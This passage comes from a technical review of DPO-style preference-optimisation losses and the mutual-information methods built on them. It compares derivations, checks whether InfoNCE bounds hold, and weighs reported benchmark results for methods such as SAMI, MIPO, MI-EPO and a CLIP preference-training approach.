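Marking can't explain everything, since IPO fell from 27.14 to 3.71 under the apparently more lenient setting. Training also differed. Xiao and colleagues tried $\beta$ as low as 0.001 for DPO, while Lv and colleagues went no lower than 0.01, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model. The highest learning rate Lv and colleagues searched was also five times Xiao and colleagues' highest.

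These differences change DPO's score by more than the gap between DPO and either new loss. So a method's lead over DPO within one paper is informative only if DPO was tuned and evaluated as carefully as the new method, and scores can't be compared across the two papers.

### Is a better estimator the reason?

Estimator quality can't explain both sets of gains, because InfoPO is supposed to raise the estimator's variance and MIO is supposed to lower it. The explanation is weaker still because MIO has the same loss as NCA, which Chen and colleagues derived without estimating mutual information.

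Lv and colleagues' table also provides an unplanned experiment on tuning, because the runs labelled MIO and those labelled NCA use the same loss function. Both sets of runs are compared with DPO on eight benchmarks for each of three models. By our count, the MIO runs win 23 of these 24 comparisons and the NCA runs win 13. The difference must come from something other than the estimator, perhaps the value of $\beta$, the averaging over tokens or luck.

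A simpler explanation for the likelihood curves is that NCA, MIO and InfoPO all contain a term that depends on the preferred response alone. Adding such a term does not require a theory of information. Cal-DPO, an earlier method by Xiao and other colleagues, adds two squared penalties to a DPO-style comparison. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* gives a form of these penalties that pulls the preferred response's log-ratio towards $1/(2\beta)$ and the rejected one's towards $-1/(2\beta)$.

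Changing the shape of the comparison does not have this effect. Tang and colleagues (2024), in a paper on what they call generalized preference optimization, treat DPO as one member of a family of losses $f(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the log-ratio margin and $f$ is convex:

| Loss | $f(z)$ | InfoNCE form? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | Yes |
| Squared (IPO) | $(z-1)^2$ | No |
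| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | No |

Written this way, the squared loss is smallest at $\Delta = 1/\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues put IPO's target at $1/(2\beta)$, so their $\beta$ is half as large for the same target. Every loss in the family gives our two example policies the same value, and each pushes the two log-probabilities in opposite directions by equal amounts. The squared and hinge losses stop widening the margin at some point, which limits how long training can push the policy in the wrong direction, but they don't restore probability that the preferred response has already lost.

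On GSM8K, IPO beats DPO in one of the four columns above and loses in the other three. SLiC beats DPO in three and loses in one, although its supervised term may contribute more to those wins than its hinge loss does.

### Evidence from other groups

Lv and colleagues' NCA runs independently test Chen and colleagues' method, and 13 wins out of 24 is close to even. This doesn't contradict the UltraInteract results, because UltraFeedback is mostly general instructions, for which Chen and colleagues suggest DPO may work better. They recommend NCA for mathematics and code, where good answers are rare and staying close to them helps.

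Papers disagree about whether other methods in the wider family improve on DPO. *Insights into Alignment* (2024), which compares several methods on Mistral models, describes IPO and KTO as improvements. *ConfPO* (2025) lists both, along with SLiC, CPO and ORPO, among the variants that show no consistent advantage over DPO, but makes an exception for SimPO.

SimPO also compares two scores with no anchor, so nothing in its loss keeps the preferred response from losing probability. In Xiao and colleagues' Mistral runs, it won 20.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 12.5% for DPO and 8.9% for both SLiC and CPO. SLiC and CPO, the two methods with a supervised term, had done best on GSM8K. InfoPO won 21.6%, barely more than SimPO. Like SimPO and unlike DPO, it averages over tokens, so its strength in chat may come from this length correction rather than from the NWJ estimator.

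## How else is mutual information used in preference training?

Some methods raise mutual information, one lowers it, and two recent ones only measure it. They also differ in which variables they consider and which negatives they use. The InfoNCE bound, which fails for ordinary preference pairs, holds for some of these choices.

### Raising the information between principles and responses

Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, trained models to follow written principles without any preference labels. In their method, SAMI, a language model writes principles such as "be concise" together with their opposites, and a constitution combines one version of each principle. For every query $x$, the model in training writes a response $y_j$ under each of $K$ constitutions $c_j$. SAMI then computes the probability of every response under every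 constitution and trains the model to match them up:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAMI}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,c_j)}{\sum_k \pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,c_j)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,c_j)}{\sum_k \pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,c_k)}\right)\right]$$

The left-hand fraction compares different responses under the same constitution, and the right-hand fraction compares different constitutions for the same response. The score is the log-probability, with no reference policy.

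The comparison over constitutions gives a valid bound even if the constitutions are deliberate opposites. Each of the $K$ constitutions serves in turn as the correct one, so all are equally likely beforehand, and $\log K$ minus this part of the loss can't exceed the mutual information between constitutions and responses. The comparison over responses is guaranteed to give a valid bound only if the constitutions are drawn independently.

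Suppose one constitution asks for a formal summary, the other asks for a casual one, and the model complies 90% of the time. The true mutual information is 0.368 nats, as with the two coins. If every query gets both constitutions, we calculate that the comparison over constitutions gives 0.368, but the comparison over responses gives 0.460, which exceeds the true value. Fränken and colleagues built two contrasting constitutions per query in their experiment with the largest model, so the comparison over responses in their loss was probably not a valid bound.

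They also generated responses at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely next token, so the query and the constitution determine the response. If two constitutions produce different responses, the constitution can be identified from the response, and the mutual information is already at its maximum of $\ln 2$. Training on those responses can't increase it. Training can still make the model's probabilities separate the constitutions more sharply, which changes the responses it writes in the next round.

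Mutual information also doesn't distinguish following a constitution from violating it, so a model that always did the opposite of its constitution would score as high as one that always obeyed. Fränken and colleagues therefore require a starting model whose behaviour already reflects the principles at least weakly in the right direction. They also kept training very short, using six gradient steps for the final Mistral model, because longer runs can lead the model to produce gibberish.

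GPT-4 judged which of two responses followed the principles better:

| Model and task | Win rate against its own starting model | Win rate against Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, helpfulness queries | 66% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B, harmlessness queries | 77% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | 71% | 47% |
| Mixtral-8×7B, summaries | 63% | 65% |

Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the principles used in the summary rows, so principles from a weaker model were enough to improve Mixtral. With 250 test queries, the standard error is about 3 points, so neither 54% nor 47% is clearly different from chance. After training on more varied principles, such as "talk like a pirate", Llama-3-70B won 60% of comparisons with its starting model on those principles and 63% on principles it hadn't seen.

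*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (Govande, 2024) compared SAMI with DPO on MT-Bench. SAMI won 57.5% of comparisons when the judge saw the principles. When the judge was asked only to pick the better answer, all the models scored within a point of 50%. SAMI therefore seems to have taught the model to follow the principles without improving its answers in general. On GSM8K, SAMI raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 1.1 points, compared with 3.2 for supervised fine-tuning. *ENIGMA* (2025) adds a SAMI-style loss to GRPO, and reports that a more efficient way of choosing the comparisons cut the time per step from about ten times that of GRPO alone to between 1.0 and 1.2 times.

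### DPO with a response to another prompt

*Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) keeps the DPO loss but changes the data. In its method, MIPO, the preferred response is the starting model's answer to the prompt, and the rejected response is the same model's answer to a random other prompt. The rejected responses are therefore independent of the prompt, as InfoNCE requires of its negatives.

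With this sampling, $\log 2$ minus the DPO loss really is a lower bound on the information between prompts and responses. The best score is the pointwise mutual information, the log density ratio for a single prompt and response:

$$s^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + C(x)$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is the response's average probability over all prompts. As with preference labels, training on a fixed set of pairs leaves this information unchanged. It changes how strongly the policy favours responses that are specific to their prompt. By our calculation, if a response is twice as likely with its prompt as on average, its weight at $\beta = 0.1$ grows by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ relative to a generic response that is equally likely for every prompt.

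MIPO also helped on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, even though a specific response isn't necessarily correct. It raised Llama-3.2-1B's average over four benchmarks from 37.7% to 45.3%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same responses lowered it to 35.5%. Reinforcement learning with access to the correct answers reached 47.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 91.7%, gained only 0.5 points with MIPO.

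Nam and colleagues also tested personalisation, where a user's context accompanies the prompt and the rejected response comes from a different context. Across five models and three datasets, MIPO beat SAMI in 8 comparisons, lost in 3 and tied in 4. That is a small advantage, given that they report MIPO's best result from several ways of choosing negatives.

The choice of negatives matters a great deal for personalisation. Negatives written for the same prompt without any context beat responses borrowed from other prompts by 3 to 30%, probably because the policy can reject the borrowed ones as off-topic. Random strings of letters and digits did worse than MIPO's usual negatives, although both are independent of the prompt. Adding more negatives helped, which Nam and colleagues attribute to a tighter bound on mutual information. The bound does tighten here, but less noisy gradients could produce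 the same gain.

Rewarding mutual information under the current policy was less reliable. On one personalisation dataset, reinforcement learning with this reward alone lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's win rate from 63.5% to 39.7%, while MIPO raised it to 78.8%. When Nam and colleagues added a language-model judge's scores to the reward, the resulting Qwen2.5-7B model beat the one trained with MIPO on all three datasets. Increasing mutual information is evidently not enough by itself, but it can be useful alongside a measure of quality.

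### Lowering the information between prompts and responses

*Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* goes in the opposite direction, with a penalty on the information between prompts and responses. It starts from the RLHF objective and replaces $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ in the KL penalty with a prior $\zeta(y)$ that doesn't depend on the prompt. Averaged over prompts, the new penalty splits into two parts:

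$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\zeta\big)\Big] = I(X;Y) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\zeta)$$

where $\bar\pi(y)$ is the policy's average over prompts. Choosing $\zeta = \bar\pi$ makes the right-hand divergence zero, so the objective becomes the expected reward minus $\beta\, I(X;Y)$.

This penalty discourages the policy from using the prompt unless doing so earns enough reward. For example, suppose one of two equally likely prompts asks for a formal summary and the other for a casual one, with a reward of 1 for the right tone and 0 for the wrong one. At $\beta = 1$, we calculate that the best policy gets the tone right 73% of the time. With a reference policy that is right 90% of the time, the ordinary RLHF solution reaches 96%, because it keeps the reference policy's dependence on the prompt, which the information penalty discards.

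For a fixed $\zeta$, the derivation of DPO works as before with $\zeta(y)$ in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\zeta(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\zeta(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

The paper claims that eight known methods are special cases of this loss, each with its own $\zeta$. These are five of them:

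| Method | Prior that recovers it | What the prior depends on besides the response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ | Prompt |
| DICE (repeated rounds of DPO) | The previous round's policy | Prompt |
| Entropy-controlled DPO | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1-\eta}$ | Prompt, current policy |
| R-DPO (adds a term for length) | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda\lvert y\rvert}$ | Prompt |
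| SimPO | $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1-1/\lvert y\rvert}\,e^{\pm\gamma/2\beta}$ | Prompt, current policy, label |

Here $|y|$ is the response's length, $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are method-specific settings, and $\gamma$ is SimPO's required margin. The sign in SimPO's prior is plus for a preferred response and minus for a rejected one. The other three methods, TDPO, TIS-DPO and SparsePO, work token by token, and their priors also depend on the prompt and the current policy.

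None of the eight priors is a function of the response alone, so none of these methods penalises mutual information. Even ordinary DPO fits only after dropping the assumption that turned the penalty into $I(X;Y)$. If $\zeta$ may depend on anything, the loss includes every pairwise logistic loss, because setting $\zeta = \pi_\theta\,e^{-s/\beta}$ gives $-\log\sigma(s_w - s_l)$ for any score $s$. The unification is therefore algebraically correct but shows little about what the methods have in common.

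The paper also proposes learning the prior $\zeta$ together with the policy, and proves that this can only lower the minimum of the loss. A lower loss doesn't imply a better policy, because a prior that gives preferred responses low probability and rejected ones high probability reduces the loss even if $\pi_\theta$ never changes. The paper has no experiments that could show whether learning the prior helps.

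### Making responses reflect a preference vector

*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* deals with users who want different trade-offs. Its method, MI-EPO, puts a preference vector $w$ in the prompt, for example 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness. The goal is to raise the information that a response carries about the vector and about the judges' feedback. The chain rule for mutual information splits this into

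$$I(Y;W\mid X) + \sum_k w_k\, I(Y;C_k\mid X,W)$$

where $C_k$ is the feedback on objective $k$. For the feedback terms, MI-EPO uses one DPO loss per objective and relies on Xiao and colleagues' account of DPO, so it inherits the faults in that derivation.

The term for the preference vector is better justified as a bound on mutual information. The policy generates a response under $w^+$, and the loss compares $w^+$ with an independently drawn vector $w^-$ for the same response. Each vector's score is $\beta_w$ times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference policy under that vector. Because the draws are independent, $\log 2$ minus this loss is a valid lower bound on $I(Y;W\mid X)$ for the policy that generated the responses.

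When computing the gradient, MI-EPO treats the log-ratio under $w^+$ as a constant, so the update only lowers the response's probability under $w^-$. If the two vectors are nearly the same, a response that suits both still loses probability under $w^-$. According to the paper, the purpose is to avoid overfitting to the policy's own responses.

The experiments compare MI-EPO with MO-ODPO, which is the same method with $\beta_w = 0$, so they test the extra term directly. Hypervolume measures how wide a range of good trade-offs the policy can reach. On a safety task with Alpaca-7B, it rose from 1.54 to 2.70, a gain of 75%, although the text gives 68.8%. The spread of rewards under a single vector fell by about half. With Qwen3-8B, the hypervolume rose from 1.68 to 1.98 for two objectives and from 3.12 to 5.84 for three. Reward models scored the responses, so the results don't show whether people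 would notice the difference.

### Measuring information to adjust each pair

RMiPO, the method that Liao and colleagues propose, uses pointwise mutual information to set a separate margin for each pair. It takes the log-probability of a response given the prompt and subtracts the log-probability without the prompt. If $\Delta_{\mathrm{pmi}}$ is the preferred response's value minus the rejected one's, the required margin is

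$$\gamma = \gamma_{\min} + (\gamma_{\max} - \gamma_{\min})\,e^{-\max(0,\,\Delta_{\mathrm{pmi}})}$$

A pair gets the largest margin when the rejected response is at least as specific to the prompt as the preferred one. If the preferred response is more specific by 1 nat, 37% of the adjustable margin remains, and at 3 nats, 5% remains. Subtracting the log-probability without the prompt removes the advantage of stock phrases such as "That's a great question". The resulting score doesn't measure correctness, since "Sydney" and "Canberra" can be equally specific to a question about Australia's capital. Liao and colleagues report better results than existing methods on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, with at least 15% less training overhead.

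*Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model "comprehends" each response by estimating the average entropy of its next-token predictions without the prompt and subtracting the average with the prompt. This difference is a rough substitute for mutual information. Entropy depends on how confident the predictions are, not on whether they match the actual tokens, so a model that gives "Canberra" a high probability gets a high value even if the response says "Sydney".

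On 20,000 pairs from a safety dataset, two 7-billion-parameter models tended to have higher values for the preferred response when the request was unsafe, and for the rejected response when it was safe. Zhao and colleagues split the pairs at the median gap between the two values and ran DPO on each half. Mistral did better on two safety benchmarks after training on the half with small gaps, by 1.28% on StrongReject and 4% on XSTest. Training on the half with large gaps produced wider reward margins, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as overfitting. But the two halves may also differ in length, style or difficulty, so the split doesn't prove that the larger gaps caused the worse results.

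B-DPO multiplies the two log-ratios by different weights, giving the smaller weight to the response with the higher value. The reported safety improvement on StrongReject is 8.01% for Qwen-2-7B. However, unequal weights stop the partition function $Z(x)$ from cancelling, so the loss no longer follows from the Bradley–Terry model and the RLHF solution.

The six methods compare as follows:

| Method | Information between | Use | Negatives | InfoNCE bound |
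|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMI | Constitution and response | Raised | Other constitutions, and responses written under them | Valid for constitutions; responses need independent draws |
| MIPO | Prompt or context and response | Raised in the policy's preferences, fixed in the data | Responses to random prompts or contexts | Valid |
| MI-DPO | Prompt and response | Lowered | Rejected response to the same prompt | Not used |
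| MI-EPO | Preference vector and response, feedback and response | Raised | Another vector for the same response, or the rejected response | Valid for vectors only |
| RMiPO | Prompt and response | Sets a margin | Rejected response to the same prompt | Not used |
| B-DPO | Prompt and response | Sets two weights | Rejected response to the same prompt | Not used |

### Preference losses for image–text models

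The scores in DPO and in contrastive learning usually have little in common, but they coincide when DPO trains a contrastive model. *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization* (Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues, 2024) applies DPO to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image–text pairs to give matching images and texts similar embeddings. One aim was to make CLIP resist typographic attacks, in which, for example, someone writes "cat" on a picture of a dog and CLIP labels the picture as a cat. In this example, the picture is the prompt, "dog" is the preferred response and "cat" is the rejected one.

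Let $u_\theta(x)$ be the embedding of the image and $v(y)$ the embedding of a label, with the text encoder frozen. The similarity score is $f_\theta(x,y) = u_\theta(x)^\top v(y)/\tau$, and a softmax over the available labels turns it into a policy:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = f_\theta(x,y) - \log\sum_i e^{f_\theta(x,y_i)}$$

The sum is the same for "dog" and "cat", so it cancels when we subtract one log-probability from the other. The reference model's sum cancels in the same way. What remains of DPO's margin is

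$$h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l) = \frac{1}{\tau}\big(u_\theta(x) - u_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)^\top\big(v(y_w) - v(y_l)\big)$$

DPO multiplies this by $\beta$, so the two temperatures appear together as $\beta/\tau$. If we remove the reference model and set $\beta = 1$, the loss is ordinary InfoNCE with one negative and embedding similarity as the score. With the reference model, the loss measures how much the similarities have changed since the start of training.

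The gradient moves the image's embedding in the direction $v(y_w) - v(y_l)$, towards "dog" and away from "cat". Afzali and colleagues add a KL penalty on clean images to preserve CLIP's pretrained knowledge. They report that preference training beat standard contrastive methods on typographic attacks while keeping accuracy on other tasks. They also used the same approach to reduce gender bias.

They also argue that DPO lowers the rejected label's probability faster than it raises the preferred one's, but their own gradient suggests a more even effect. If the label embeddings have unit length, a small gradient step raises the similarity to "dog" by exactly as much as it lowers the similarity to "cat". It also raises the similarity to "puppy" if the embedding of "puppy" is closer to "dog" than to "cat". Related labels can therefore gain together, unlike the paraphrases in Razin and colleagues'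 test.
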